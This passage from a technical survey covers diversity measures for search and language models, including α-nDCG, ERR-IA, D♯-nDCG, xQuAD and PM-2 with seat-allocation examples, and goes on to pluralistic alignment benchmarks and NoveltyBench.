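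They then examined pseudo-relevance feedback, a well-established way to improve search scores in which an engine assumes that its top results are relevant, adds typical words from them to the query and searches again. With α at 0, two versions of it scored higher than an ordinary ranking, and the gains were statistically significant at most list lengths. At 0.5 the improvement was gone, and at higher values both versions scored below the ordinary ranking, though not significantly.

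A likely reason is that words from the top results bring in more documents like them. The loss may not always occur, since Zhai and colleagues found a small rise in subtopic precision from a similar technique. But the experiment shows that developers who tune an engine with a measure that doesn't count repetition can adopt a technique that adds little new information.

### Rival measures

Agrawal and colleagues objected that α-nDCG takes no account of how common each intent is or how well a document serves it. Their alternative was NDCG-IA, the main measure in their experiments with IA-Select:

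NDCG-IA = Σ P(c|q) × nDCG for intent c

They applied it to the list that IA-Select chose in the earlier example, where 70% of users had one intent and 30% the other. The list scored 0.7396 for the larger group and 0.6612 for the smaller, so its NDCG-IA is 0.7 × 0.7396 + 0.3 × 0.6612, or 0.7161. The formula gives the following scores for the other two lists in that example:

| List | Users satisfied | NDCG-IA |
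|---|---|---|
| IA-Select: d1, d8, d2, d9, d10 | 63.0% | 0.716 |
| Five best for the larger group: d1 to d5 | 48.5% | 0.700 |
| Sorted by initial score: d1, d2, d3, d8, d9 | 62.7% | 0.764 |

The list with nothing for the smaller group scores almost as well as IA-Select's, because it is perfect for the other 70%. Tetsuya Sakai made the same criticism in a keynote paper for a workshop volume edited by Macdonald, Wang and Clarke (2011). An engine can score very well on such measures by returning many documents for a likely intent, without diversifying at all. A perfect score is also usually impossible, since one order is seldom ideal for every intent. Agrawal and colleagues knew of no way to find the highest achievable score except by trying every list.

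Two other measures keep α-nDCG's penalty for repetition but change the rest. Let w be the share of users with a given intent, and let G(k) now be the sum of w × (1 − α)^r over the intents that document k serves. *Increasing evaluation sensitivity to diversity* (Golbus, Aslam and Clarke, 2013) presents the whole family of measures in this form.

ERR-IA, the intent-aware version of expected reciprocal rank, assumes that users read from the top and stop at the first page that satisfies them. If a relevant page does so with probability α, the score is

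ERR-IA = α × (G(1) + G(2)/2 + G(3)/3 + …)

Novelty- and rank-biased precision comes from Clarke, Kolla and Vechtomova (2009), in *An Effectiveness Measure for Ambiguous and Underspecified Queries*. It assumes that a reader moves on from each result to the next with a fixed probability β. Apart from a constant that sets the scale, it equals

G(1) + β × G(2) + β² × G(3) + …

The measures differ most in how quickly a result loses value as it moves down the list:

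| Position | α-nDCG | ERR-IA | Novelty- and rank-biased precision, β = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 0.39 | 0.20 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.13 |

Sakai and others designed D♯-nDCG (pronounced "dee sharp") to correct the weakness of the intent-aware measures. It has no penalty for repetition. A document's gain is the sum of w × g over the intents, where g is a grade for how well the document serves that intent. The researchers compute an nDCG from these gains and mix it with coverage:

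D♯-nDCG = λ × coverage + (1 − λ) × nDCG of the weighted gains

Sorting documents by gain produces the ideal list, so no approximation is needed. TREC later made ERR-IA its main diversity measure, and NTCIR chose D♯-nDCG. Golbus and colleagues found that the two measures ranked TREC's competing systems similarly, with a Kendall's τ of 0.82 for 2010 and 0.71 for 2011. The measures would therefore have put about 91% of the pairs of systems in the same order for 2010 and about 86% for 2011.

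### When repetition beats breadth

TREC set α to 0.5, which became common practice. *A Query-Basis Approach to Parametrizing Novelty-Biased Cumulative Gain* (Leelanupab, Zuccon and Jose, 2011) argues that at this setting the measure can score lists that repeat subtopics higher than lists that add new ones.

TREC's topic "volvo", which has five subtopics, shows how this happens. Suppose the first result covers reviews, dealers and parts. A second page on the same three subtopics would gain 3 × 1/2, or 1.5, while a page about semi trucks would gain only 1. If these are the only relevant pages, the ideal list puts the repetitive page second and scores 1 after two results. The list with the truck page second scores 0.92, although it covers four subtopics instead of three.

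A page that repeats m subtopics, each covered once before, scores lower than a page with one new subtopic only if α is above 1 − 1/m. This threshold is 0.67 for three subtopics and 0.8 for five. Leelanupab and colleagues proposed calculating a safe threshold like this for each query. *A comprehensive analysis of parameter settings for novelty-biased cumulative gain* (2012) tested the idea on lists submitted to TREC in 2009 and 2010. Varying α by query made the measure more robust and did not change how well it distinguished between systems.

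Whether the repetitive page should score higher than the truck page depends on what α represents. If a relevant page has only a 50% chance of satisfying each reader, and the five subtopics are equally common, the first page leaves half the users interested in its three subtopics unsatisfied. The repetitive page, which covers the same subtopics, would then satisfy another 15% of all users, and the truck page only 10%. If the chance were 90%, the repetitive page would satisfy another 5.4% and the truck page 18%. An α of 0.5 is therefore reasonable when pages or judgments are unreliable, but it is a poor default for anyone who mainly wants to measure breadth.

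### Independent nuggets and equal weights

The gain formula assumes that whether a user wants one nugget is independent of whether they want another. This is plausible for facts about a cruise line but fails for "UPS", where someone tracking a package has no use for facts about the university. Clarke and colleagues acknowledged that the assumption is invalid for queries with unrelated meanings and recognized the problem it can cause. If the list of nuggets contains eight facts about the university and two about the parcel service, a page with six of the university facts gains 6 and the parcel company's tracking page gains 1, even though far more people want the tracking page.

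Clarke and colleagues' original derivation gives each nugget its own probability of being wanted. They replaced these probabilities with the constant γ only because they had no data on users' preferences. Later versions restored the weights, which answers Agrawal and colleagues' objection in principle. But TREC had no measurements of what share of users wanted each subtopic, so its organizers still weighted the subtopics equally. Dividing each meaning's weight among its nuggets would at least keep a meaning from gaining weight just because someone wrote more nuggets for it.

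The penalty for repetition is open to dispute. Clarke and colleagues concede that a second source can make readers more confident that a fact is correct. Sakai's keynote paper adds that people with an informational intent may want several relevant documents, which α-nDCG treats as redundant.

Researchers also disagree about how much of an α-nDCG score reflects diversity. In *Analysis of Various Evaluation Measures for Diversity*, Chandar and Carterette generated random lists, independently setting relevance and coverage to low, medium or high. Differences in coverage explained 52% of the variation in α-nDCG, and differences in relevance explained 16%. For ERR-IA, the figures were 29% and 22%. By this test, α-nDCG measures diversity better than ERR-IA does.

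Golbus and colleagues looked at real search results and came to a less favorable view. They cite an experiment in which the best available diversification methods raised a good list's α-nDCG over 100 results from about 0.35 to 0.45. Deleting the irrelevant documents, with no attempt to diversify, raised it to almost 0.6. The findings are compatible, because real lists contain many irrelevant documents and removing them leaves room for useful ones. Relevance and coverage also usually go together in real engines. Of the 48 result lists from TREC 2009 that Chandar and Carterette examined, 41 were at the same level for both, and none combined high relevance with low coverage. A higher α-nDCG score is therefore weak evidence that an engine has become better at diversifying.

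### Comparing the scores with users' preferences

A higher score on any of these formulas doesn't guarantee that people will prefer the list. Sanderson, Paramita and colleagues (2010), in *Do User Preferences and Evaluation Measures Line Up?*, tested this with 296 Mechanical Turk workers. They made 79 pairs of result lists from different systems' submissions to TREC's 2009 diversity task, with both lists in a pair answering the same query. The two lists had the same number of relevant documents in the top ten but differed in diversity. Workers saw them side by side and chose the better one.

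In a pilot, the researchers showed people only the ambiguous query and asked them to judge the lists for all its meanings at once. People could not do this reliably, so in the main study each worker judged the lists for only one subtopic. The researchers then combined the votes across subtopics to find the overall winner.

| Measure | Pairs with different scores | Users preferred the list with the higher score | Users preferred the other list |
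|---|---|---|---|
| α-nDCG | 78 | 64% | 31% |
| Coverage of subtopics | 78 | 69% | 26% |
| Novelty- and rank-biased precision | 79 | 65% | 30% |
| Intent-aware precision | 47 | 60% | 38% |

In the remaining pairs, users' votes were tied. Agreement with α-nDCG was better than chance and rose to 69% for pairs with larger differences in score, although that increase was not significant. The results support measuring diversity in some form, but they give no reason to prefer α-nDCG to a simple count of the subtopics in the top ten, which ignores order and repetition and did at least as well.

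The workers' comments support the same conclusion. Of 1,307 comments that explained a preference, 66 mentioned the range of results and only 11 mentioned duplicates. Since each worker had a single subtopic in mind, the study could not show whether people value a list that also serves other users. *A Comparative Analysis of Cascade Measures for Novelty and Diversity* (Soboroff, Clarke and colleagues, 2011) compared several of these measures and advised researchers to keep reporting a variety of them.

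### Scoring responses without an ideal list

The last step of α-nDCG, dividing by the score of an ideal list, is the hardest to apply to a language model. Every search engine in a TREC test chooses from the same collection, so all of them face the same maximum score and the same difficulty in scoring well. That difficulty depends on the collection. Golbus and colleagues point out that nearly any list of relevant pages for the query "bart sf" will be diverse, because each of its three subtopics has between 60 and 78 relevant pages. For "ct jobs", however, one subtopic has 261 and another has only two.

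A model can write a response for any intent, so no fixed set of texts determines the best list it could have produced. An obvious substitute is to sample several responses and treat them as the collection. Suppose two models each write three responses to "UPS", and α is 0.5:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Responses, in order | Parcel service, parcel service, parcel service | Parcel service, parcel service, power supply |
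| Gains | 1, 1/2, 1/4 | 1, 1/2, 1 |
| Total after the rank discount | 1.44 | 1.82 |
| Total for the best order of the same responses | 1.44 | 1.88 |
| Normalized score | 1.00 | 0.97 |

Model A gets a perfect score because its responses are identical, so every order is the best order, and this would also be true of 100 identical samples. Model B covers more and has a higher total, but it loses points because the order of its samples was slightly short of the best order. Normalizing against a model's own samples therefore measures only how well they are ordered, which is due to chance when the model draws them independently.

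Researchers could instead build one ideal list from the responses of all the models they are comparing. If a third model's response mentions the university, the ideal total rises to 2.13 and the scores become 0.68 for A and 0.85 for B, which ranks them correctly. But adding another model to the comparison could change the existing scores, and missing an intent would not lower a model's score if all the other models missed it too.

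A list of intents from outside the models would solve that, though someone must still decide how much one response may contain. If each response can serve only one meaning, the ideal total is again 2.13. If a response can explain all three, the ideal list is three copies of the same long answer, with gains of 3, 1.5 and 0.75 and a total of 4.32 after the discount for position. A model that wrote this answer three times would score 1, while a model that wrote a separate response for each meaning would score 0.49. The formula discounts results that appear lower in the list but doesn't account for their length.

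Search evaluators have dealt with length before. Sakai's keynote describes an NTCIR task called 1CLICK, in which systems returned a text of at most 140 or 500 Japanese characters instead of a list of links. The organizers planned to score the texts by their nuggets and to reward systems that put the important ones first and minimized reading. Sakai's *Concordance Test Results for the Diversity U-measures* describes a measure that discounts information by how much text the user has read before reaching it, not by its rank. Either approach would lower the score of the long answer about "UPS" for making parcel customers read about universities.

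Another possibility is to give up normalization. Clarke and colleagues note that the total can serve as a measure by itself, and cite a study in which unnormalized totals matched users' satisfaction better than nDCG did. For independent samples, the rank discount can go too, since their order means nothing. If m responses in a set serve an intent, their gains for it add up to

1 + (1 − α) + (1 − α)² + … + (1 − α)^(m−1) = (1 − (1 − α)^m) / α

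With α at 0.5, a second response for the same intent raises this from 1 to 1.5, and no number of repetitions can bring it above 2. Multiplying by α and weighting each intent by its share of users gives

Σ w × (1 − (1 − α)^m)

which is IA-Select's objective when every response satisfies the users it is meant for with probability α. The result lies between 0 and 1 and needs no ideal list, because it is the chance that a random user finds something useful in the set. With the shares of 60%, 30% and 10% used earlier for "UPS" and an α of 0.8, model A's set would satisfy 59.5% of users and model B's 81.6%. This score requires the intent shares and an honest estimate of α, which for chatbots would have to come from users. NoveltyBench's utility measure for sampled responses also does without an ideal list.

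### From retrieved documents to written answers

In 2026, researchers use α-nDCG mainly in retrieval-augmented generation, where an ideal list does exist because the documents come from a fixed collection. When a language model writes a long report from ten documents, it helps if the documents contain different facts. In *Search for Coverage*, Ju, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a search model to favor documents that answer many parts of a question. They report that the model improved nugget coverage by 10% over strong alternatives without making the documents less relevant.

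Tu, Kurumthottam and Suel (2026), in *Decompose, Estimate, Select*, added an explicit selection step to a search model trained in a similar way. Their system works as follows:

1. A language model breaks the question into ten subquestions.
2. The search model ranks 100 candidate documents.
3. Another model predicts which documents answer which subquestions.
4. Greedy selection picks ten documents, each time taking the one that answers the most subquestions not yet covered.

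On 56 questions from a 2024 TREC track, the ten documents had an α-nDCG of 0.625 when the search model was trained only for relevance. Training for coverage raised it to 0.656, and the selection step raised it to 0.702. The 0.702 is slightly optimistic because the researchers chose one of the system's settings on the same questions. A selector with perfect information about which nuggets each document contained reached 0.887.

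The share of nuggets that the ten documents covered rose much less, from 74.4% to 77.0%, so most of the improvement in α-nDCG must have come from placing new nuggets earlier or repeating fewer of them. That matters to a person who reads from the top and may stop. A language model receives all ten documents at once, so it is less clear that the order should count so much.

Tu and colleagues then had the language model Qwen2.5-7B write answers of about 12 sentences from different selections of ten documents. They measured what share of the nuggets in the documents reached the answer:

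| Documents selected by | Nuggets covered by the documents | Share of those that reached the answer | All nuggets in the answer | Factual sentences that the cited documents support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage-trained search model | 79.1% | 29.4% | 23.9% | 71.5% |
| Full system | 79.9% | 32.6% | 26.6% | 71.1% |
| Selector that knew the nuggets | 88.8% | 27.5% | 24.7% | 64.2% |

The best selection covered nearly nine percentage points more nuggets than the full system's, but the answers written from it were no more complete. After correction for multiple comparisons, none of the differences between the two sets of answers was significant. The full system also did not reliably improve on the plain ranking. On a second collection, its answers contained fewer nuggets than the plain ranking's, and across both collections the difference was close to zero. The researchers suggest that when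 documents have few facts in common, a short answer has to jump between unrelated points. The answers also came from a small 2024 model, and a current one might use its sources better.

The writing step offered more room for improvement. Tu and colleagues asked the model to review its first answer, name the documents it had underused and write a new answer of about 18 sentences from the same ten documents. After two rounds, the answer included 39.1% of the documents' nuggets, up from 32.6%, but a third round undid part of the gain. Asking for 18 sentences at the start made no difference, so length alone doesn't explain the improvement.

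They also tried giving the model the text of the nuggets it had missed. The share that appeared in the answer rose to 77.1%, but the share of sentences that the cited documents supported fell from 70.3% to 41.3%, because the model repeated the supplied facts but could not attribute them to a source. A chatbot developer who gives a model a list of intents to cover could similarly get answers that mention each intent but give little reliable information about it.

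## xQuAD and PM-2: covering every intent or giving each its share

Suppose, as before, that 60% of the people who type "UPS" want the parcel service, 30% the power supply and 10% the university. A search engine with room for four results could try to give everyone something useful, which is the aim of a method called xQuAD, or it could divide the results in proportion to demand, which is the aim of another called PM-2. Researchers who study how language models should handle disagreement between people have since drawn the same distinction.

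### xQuAD: adding unserved sub-queries to relevance

IA-Select takes its intents from a subject directory and has no separate term for how well a page matches the query as typed. Santos, Macdonald and Ounis (2010), in *Exploiting Query Reformulations for Web Search Result Diversification*, changed both. Their method, xQuAD (for "explicit query aspect diversification"), represents each intent by a sub-query, which is a more specific search such as "java development kit" for "java". It builds a list by greedy selection, each time adding the document d with the highest value of

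(1 − λ) × P(d|q) + λ × Σ P(c|q) × P(d|c) × Π (1 − P(e|c))

Here P(d|q) is document d's relevance to the original query q, P(c|q) is the importance of sub-query c, and P(d|c) is the document's relevance to that sub-query. The product runs over every document e already in the list and gives the probability that none of them satisfies c, so a sub-query counts for less once the list contains a good document for it. The formula produces an ordinary relevance ranking when λ is 0 and becomes IA-Select's score, with sub-queries in place of categories, when λ is 1.

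Santos and colleagues wanted sub-queries that reflected what people search for, but they had no search logs. In late July 2009, they typed that year's 50 TREC queries into three commercial search engines and collected both the suggestions that appear as a user types and the related searches shown beside the results. This gave them an average of 7 to 16 sub-queries per query, depending on the engine and the type of output. The engines probably derived these from their own logs, so the method gave outsiders indirect evidence of users' intents, though not of how common each intent was.

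To fill that gap, they estimated each sub-query's importance from the number of results Google reported for it, and from results in their own collection. Weighting all sub-queries equally usually worked better. This is weak evidence against using shares, because the measures also weighted TREC's subtopics equally, so a method would not have scored higher for getting the true shares right.

### PM-2: assigning places like seats in a parliament

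Dang and Croft (2012), in *Diversity by Proportionality*, instead wanted each intent's share of the list to match its popularity. If 90% of the documents about "java" concern the programming language and 10% the island, they would prefer a list with nine pages about the language and one about the island to a list with five of each. They compared the places in a list to seats in a parliament, the intents to parties, and the popularity of each intent to votes.

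They adapted the Sainte-Laguë method, which New Zealand uses to allocate parliamentary seats. If an intent has share v and already holds s places, the next place goes to the intent with the largest

v / (2s + 1)

The divisor is twice s + ½, so the rule works much like rounding to the nearest whole number. An older alternative, the D'Hondt method, divides by s + 1, which is closer to rounding down and slightly favors large parties. In an example from *Multiwinner Approval Rules as Apportionment Methods* (2016) with four parties and ten seats, D'Hondt gives all ten seats to the two largest parties, while Sainte-Laguë gives one seat to each of the two smallest.

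A politician normally belongs to one party, but a page can serve several intents. Dang and Croft's simpler method, PM-1, ignores this and assigns each page to the intent it fits best. PM-2 allows for it in three steps:

1. It uses the Sainte-Laguë rule to find the intent with the strongest claim to the next place.
2. It scores each page as λ × (that intent's quotient × the page's relevance to it) + (1 − λ) × (the same product, added up over all the other intents), and picks the highest.
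3. It divides the place among the intents in proportion to the page's relevance to each.

Suppose PM-2 is filling the first place for "UPS" and λ is 0.5. A page about the parcel service has a relevance of 0.9 to that intent and zero to the others, so it scores 0.27. An overview page has a relevance of 0.6 to all three meanings and scores 0.30, so PM-2 picks the overview. PM-2 then credits each intent with a third of a place, and the parcel service still has the highest priority for the next one.

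In the formula, v can stand for the share of users with an intent. Dang and Croft instead defined it as the share of documents about that intent in a larger set of search results. The two shares can be very different.

### Four places for "UPS"

If each page serves only one meaning, the Sainte-Laguë rule fills four places as follows:

| Place | Parcel service (0.6) | Power supply (0.3) | University (0.1) | Place goes to |
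|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **0.60** | 0.30 | 0.10 | Parcel service |
| 2 | 0.20 | **0.30** | 0.10 | Power supply |
| 3 | **0.20** | 0.10 | 0.10 | Parcel service |
| 4 | **0.12** | 0.10 | 0.10 | Parcel service |

Of the first four places, the parcel service gets three, the power supply one and the university none. The university and the power supply tie for the fifth place, so the university appears by the sixth. After ten places, the parcel service has six, the power supply three and the university one, which matches their shares.

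A coverage rule behaves differently if every page fully satisfies the people who want its subject. A second parcel page then adds nothing, so the rule picks one page for each meaning. Those three pages satisfy everyone, while the four pages picked by the seat rule satisfy 90% of users.

The gap narrows when pages are less reliable. The next table scores both lists by IA-Select's objective, the chance that at least one result satisfies a random user. Each page satisfies the stated share of the people who want its subject, independently of the other pages.

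| People a page satisfies | Places under the coverage rule | Users satisfied | Users satisfied by the seat rule's 3, 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1, 1, 1 (one to spare) | 100% | 90% |
| 80% | 2, 1, 1 | 89.6% | 83.5% |
| 50% | 2, 2, 0 or 3, 1, 0 | 67.5% | 67.5% |

At 50%, the coverage rule leaves out the university too. So if a chatbot often gets details wrong, its developer has a reason to have it answer the most common intent more than once, even if the only goal is to satisfy as many users as possible.

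### Results on TREC's queries

Santos and colleagues first gave xQuAD the subtopics that TREC's assessors had written, to see how well it worked with a correct list of intents. They gave IA-Select the same subtopics. They then replaced the subtopics with the search engines' suggestions. The table shows α-nDCG for the first ten results, starting from rankings by three standard formulas:

| Ranking formula | No diversification | MMR | IA-Select, true subtopics | xQuAD, true subtopics | xQuAD, suggestions from three engines |
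|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.186 | 0.150 | 0.119 | 0.227 | 0.158 to 0.186 |
| DPH | 0.212 | 0.211 | 0.157 | 0.243 | 0.189 to 0.236 |
| Hiemstra's model | 0.096 | 0.096 | 0.086 | 0.104 | 0.118 to 0.127 |

With the true subtopics, xQuAD improved all three rankings. With suggestions, it did not improve BM25, and its effect on DPH depended on which search engine supplied the suggestions. But suggestions helped the weakest ranking more than the true subtopics did.

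IA-Select lowered every score even though it was given the true subtopics. One likely reason is that this version didn't use relevance to the original query. For BM25 and DPH, xQuAD worked best with λ at about 0.15, which left most of the weight on that relevance. Tuning λ also gave xQuAD an advantage over IA-Select, which had no parameter to tune.

Dang and Croft compared xQuAD with PM-2 on 98 queries from TREC's 2009 and 2010 tasks. Both methods reordered the same 50 pages for each query. These are the α-nDCG scores for the first 20 results:

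| Source of the intents | Queries from | No diversification | xQuAD | PM-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC's subtopics | 2009 | 0.298 | 0.330 | 0.347 |
| TREC's subtopics | 2010 | 0.324 | 0.407 | 0.455 |
| Search engine suggestions | 2009 | 0.288 | 0.300 | 0.320 |
| Search engine suggestions | 2010 | 0.327 | 0.358 | 0.437 |
| Automatic clusters of reworded queries | Both years | 0.264 | 0.260 | 0.283 |

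PM-2 scored higher than xQuAD every time, but the difference was statistically significant only for 2010. PM-2 also lost less when suggestions replaced the true subtopics. On the 2010 queries, its gain over the original ranking fell from 0.131 to 0.111, while xQuAD's fell from 0.084 to 0.031. The automatic clusters missed many of TREC's subtopics and included others that the assessors had not listed. With these clusters, xQuAD did slightly worse than no diversification, and the simpler PM-1 scored 0.294, higher than both xQuAD and PM-2. Dang and Croft point out that users may want some of the unlisted intents, in which case the scores penalize useful pages.

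The experiments do not show that proportional lists are better than lists that cover every intent. Dang and Croft gave all the true subtopics equal shares because TREC had no data on their popularity. They did the same with the suggestions because Santos and colleagues had found that equal shares worked best. With equal shares, the seat rule gives every intent one place before giving any a second, so it is also a coverage rule. In 2010 the two methods covered nearly the same share of the true subtopics, 65% for PM-2 and 64% for xQuAD. PM-2's advantage must have come mainly from which pages it chose for each subtopic and how early it placed them.

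When the engine has found nothing for an intent, PM-2 still gives the intent a place and fills it with an irrelevant page. Among queries where the original 50 pages covered less than half of the subtopics, PM-2 raised α-nDCG for 28% and lowered it for 36%. Where the pages covered at least three quarters of the subtopics, it raised the score for 75% and lowered it for 22%. A language model that knows little about an intent may likewise fill that intent's place with a useless response.

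### Overton and distributional pluralism

People also disagree about questions that have only one meaning. Pluralistic alignment is the study of how AI systems should reflect such disagreement. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) distinguished three goals for it. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, review the later research and define the goals as follows:

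- Overton pluralism means presenting the range of views on an issue that people support or regard as defensible. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of opinions that a society finds acceptable at a given time.
- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a particular population does.
- Steerable pluralism means following a perspective that the user or developer specifies.

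Overton pluralism corresponds to covering every intent, and distributional pluralism corresponds to giving each its share. Suppose half of a city's residents want many more car-free streets, 30% want them with exemptions and 20% want no change. An Overton-pluralistic response would describe all three positions. A distributionally pluralistic model could give one position per response, as long as the positions appeared in about those proportions over many responses.

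However, a view has to pass a test that an intent does not. Nobody has to decide whether it is reasonable to want the University of Puget Sound. For a contested question, someone must decide which views are defensible, and popularity alone does not settle that. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair coverage with validity:

coverage = supported views in the response ÷ all supported views

validity = supported views in the response ÷ all views in the response

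If people support five views, a response that gives four of them and nothing else has a coverage of 80% and a validity of 100%. A response that lists 20 views, including all five, has a coverage of 100% but a validity of 25%. The second response would score higher on coverage alone, even though nobody supports 15 of its 20 views.

### Measuring the range of views

Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured coverage for eight language models on 60 questions, using a representative sample of 1,208 people in the United States. The models' average scores were between 0.35 and 0.41 out of 1, with DeepSeek V3 the highest. The researchers also built an automated version and report a correlation of 0.88 between its ranking of the models and the ranking from people's judgments.

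According to *Coordinates of Capability* (2026), the benchmark's scores had a moderate negative correlation with political neutrality. A model can be neutral and still score low if it gives a cautious, centrist answer that leaves out most of what people on either side believe.

Developers can train models for coverage directly. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026), in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, used GRPO to train small models to list several perspectives and then summarize them. The reward depended mainly on the share of reference perspectives that the response matched and the share of its own perspectives that were distinct from one another. Each perspective could match only one reference, so a model could not earn credit twice for the same idea.

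A separate test checked whether the responses expressed the reference perspectives. A 3-billion-parameter model scored 16.6 out of 100 before training, 27.2 when the prompt asked for several perspectives, and 46.7 after training. However, neither of the two main rewards penalizes a distinctive view that nobody supports. Models also wrote the reference perspectives, which people then reviewed, so the references may omit views that models rarely write.

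*Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* (Mundada, Surana and colleagues) takes its references from real online discussions instead. The method extracts individual opinions, groups similar ones and checks which groups a model's response expresses. Views taken from real discussions are more likely to be ones that someone holds, although the people who join a discussion may not represent everyone affected by the question.

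### Measuring proportions

Surveys are the most direct source of shares. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) tests models on 2,088 multiple-choice questions from the World Values Survey and the Pew Research Center. Each question comes with the distribution of answers in one or more countries, giving 28,763 country-question pairs in total. Researchers can compare the model's probabilities with the survey percentages.

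A common measure of the difference is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of shares. Wu and Bodhwani show why it isn't enough. If 70%, 20% and 10% of a group choose three answers and a model predicts 70%, 30% and 0%, the distance is only 0.1, even though the model leaves out an answer that 10% of the group chose. They also describe a population in which 80% of one half and 20% of the other choose an answer. A model that reverses these two figures is wrong about both halves but still matches the whole population exactly.

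Written answers are harder to compare because they don't come with fixed options. Yang, Wenger and So (2026), in *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge*, compared five open models with people on three tasks: thinking of unusual uses for objects, naming unrelated words and writing Harry Potter fan fiction. They used embeddings to judge which responses were close. Coverage was the share of human responses with a model response nearby. To check validity, they measured the share of model responses with a human response nearby. They calculated the same figures for a second human sample of the same size.

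| Task | Coverage: models at temperature 0.3 | Models at 1.0 | Other people | Within human range: models at 0.3 | Models at 1.0 | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses | 21% | 50% | 89% | 97% | 92% | 90% |
| Unrelated words | 22% | 55% | 89% | 99% | 97% | 93% |
| Fan fiction | 40% | 53% | 89% | 97% | 96% | 90% |

The models nearly always stayed within the range of human responses but covered only part of it. A higher temperature increased coverage but somewhat reduced validity. The models fell furthest behind on unusual responses, such as fan fiction with characters from outside the Harry Potter books. About a tenth of the responses from the second sample of people also fell outside the range, so the validity check needs careful interpretation, because a response can be new without being bad. The models had between 7 and 32 billion parameters, so the figures may not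 hold for larger current models.

Yang and colleagues present this as a test of distributional pluralism, but it does not measure whether a model gives each kind of response at the right rate. Three responses to "UPS", one for each meaning, would cover every human response even though the meanings have shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. The measure is closer to IA-Select's objective, since it counts how many people's responses the set covers.

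In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives*, Majer, Šnajder and Tutek (2026) tested both goals on the same material. They grouped sentences from 1,000 human reviews of each book by meaning, then assigned sentences from other human reviews and from models' reviews to the groups. For Overton pluralism, they counted the groups that the models covered. For distributional pluralism, they used the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. Some models and prompts came close to covering the full range but still missed the distributional goal, because the rarer groups appeared much less often than in human reviews.

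A model may also be better at stating the right proportions than at following them. Yang and colleagues cite Meister and others, who found that asking a model to state a population's distribution of opinions was generally more accurate than estimating it from the model's sampled answers. A developer could use the stated shares to decide how many responses each view receives, but would still need to check them against survey data.

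### When each aim is right

Coverage suits a person who needs one thing and can recognize it, like the users in Cooper's example. It also suits a person weighing a decision, who may want to hear a good argument even if few people make it.

Proportions matter when readers will treat a set as a sample. If 90% of a book's readers liked it, a chatbot that summarizes opinion with two favorable and two hostile reviews misleads the user, though it covers both views. The same applies to a model that stands in for survey respondents. Proportions also make sense when many people each see one response, as with story ideas or recommendations, because the model can avoid giving everyone the same few ideas.

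A developer can wait until after training to choose between the aims. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, train a small group of scoring functions and give each a weight. For any two responses, the total weight of the functions that score the first higher should match the share of human raters who prefer it. Each function then produces its own version of the language model. The developer can show one response from every version, which the researchers suggest for advice and brainstorming, or pick a single version at random according to the weights, which they suggest for creative work.

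### Minorities in short lists

Proportional shares can leave less common intents with nothing when there are few places. With two intents and k places, the Sainte-Laguë rule gives the smaller intent a place only if its share is above 1/(2k). The threshold is 25% for two places, 12.5% for four and 5% for ten. A chatbot that shows two responses would give both to the more common intent even if almost a quarter of users wanted something else. Random sampling in exact proportion to the shares can also miss an intent. Four independent samples would all miss one with a 10% share 66% of the time.

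Some parliaments deliberately make a party's first seat harder to win. *Phragmén's and Thiele's election methods* (2016) explains that Sweden has used a modified Sainte-Laguë method since 1952, originally with a first divisor of 1.4 instead of 1. Sweden chose 1.4 because it was expected to produce a politically desired result, and the number had no special mathematical justification. With that divisor, the university would not appear until seventh place.

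Sarwar, Addanki and colleagues (2020), in *Search Result Diversification with Guarantee of Topic Proportionality*, objected that PM-2 may leave out less popular topics. Their method looks for the most relevant set that has at least one document for every topic and keeps the numbers roughly proportional. To make the problem manageable, it first allows fractions of documents and then rounds them at random, so the proportions hold on average but not in every list. With one way of finding topics automatically, its α-nDCG was 5.5% higher than PM-2's. With another, combining it with PM-2 raised PM-2's score by 3.2%.

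For "UPS", giving each intent at least one of the four places changes the split from 3, 1, 0 to 2, 1, 1. This need not make the list less proportional. Both lists have a total variation distance of 0.15 from the true shares, because the first gives the parcel service 0.15 too much and the second gives the university 0.15 too much. If users need only one good result, the second list is clearly better.

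A minimum for each intent works only if there are at least as many places as intents. TREC's 2009 topics had 4.9 subtopics on average, too many for a chatbot that shows four responses, each covering one subtopic. The developer would have to leave out the rarest intents or let one response cover several of them briefly, like the overview page that PM-2 chose.

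## NoveltyBench: counting distinct answers in repeated samples

TREC's assessors could score a list of results because they had already written down the query's subtopics. Most chatbot prompts don't come with listed subtopics. *NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) works without them by sampling a model ten times on the same prompt and counting how many of the responses differ enough that a user who had seen one would benefit from seeing another.

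### The prompts and the classifier

The benchmark has 1,100 prompts. The researchers wrote 100 of them to cover random choices ("Roll a make-believe 20-sided die"), facts with many right answers ("List a capital city in Africa"), creative writing and opinions. The other 1,000 come from WildChat, the collection of real conversations that Infinity-Chat also draws on. GPT-4o selected these prompts because they allow several valid answers, and its choices matched human labels on 85% of a sample.

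GPT-4o's instructions also told it to reject anything that was not a single clear request, and gave "espresso machine" as an example of a prompt to reject. A bare "jaguar" or "UPS" would be rejected too. NoveltyBench therefore leaves out ambiguous requests and tests those with one meaning and many good answers.

Two stories with the same plot but different character names count as one answer, because the second adds little for someone who has read the first. To apply this standard automatically, the researchers labeled 1,100 pairs of responses and trained a small language model, DeBERTa, on 1,000 of them. The main text reports that it agreed with the human labels on 79% of the remaining 100 pairs, but an appendix gives 71% for what appears to be the same classifier. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* rechecked the classifier on 100 pairs from Infinity-Chat and found 88% agreement.

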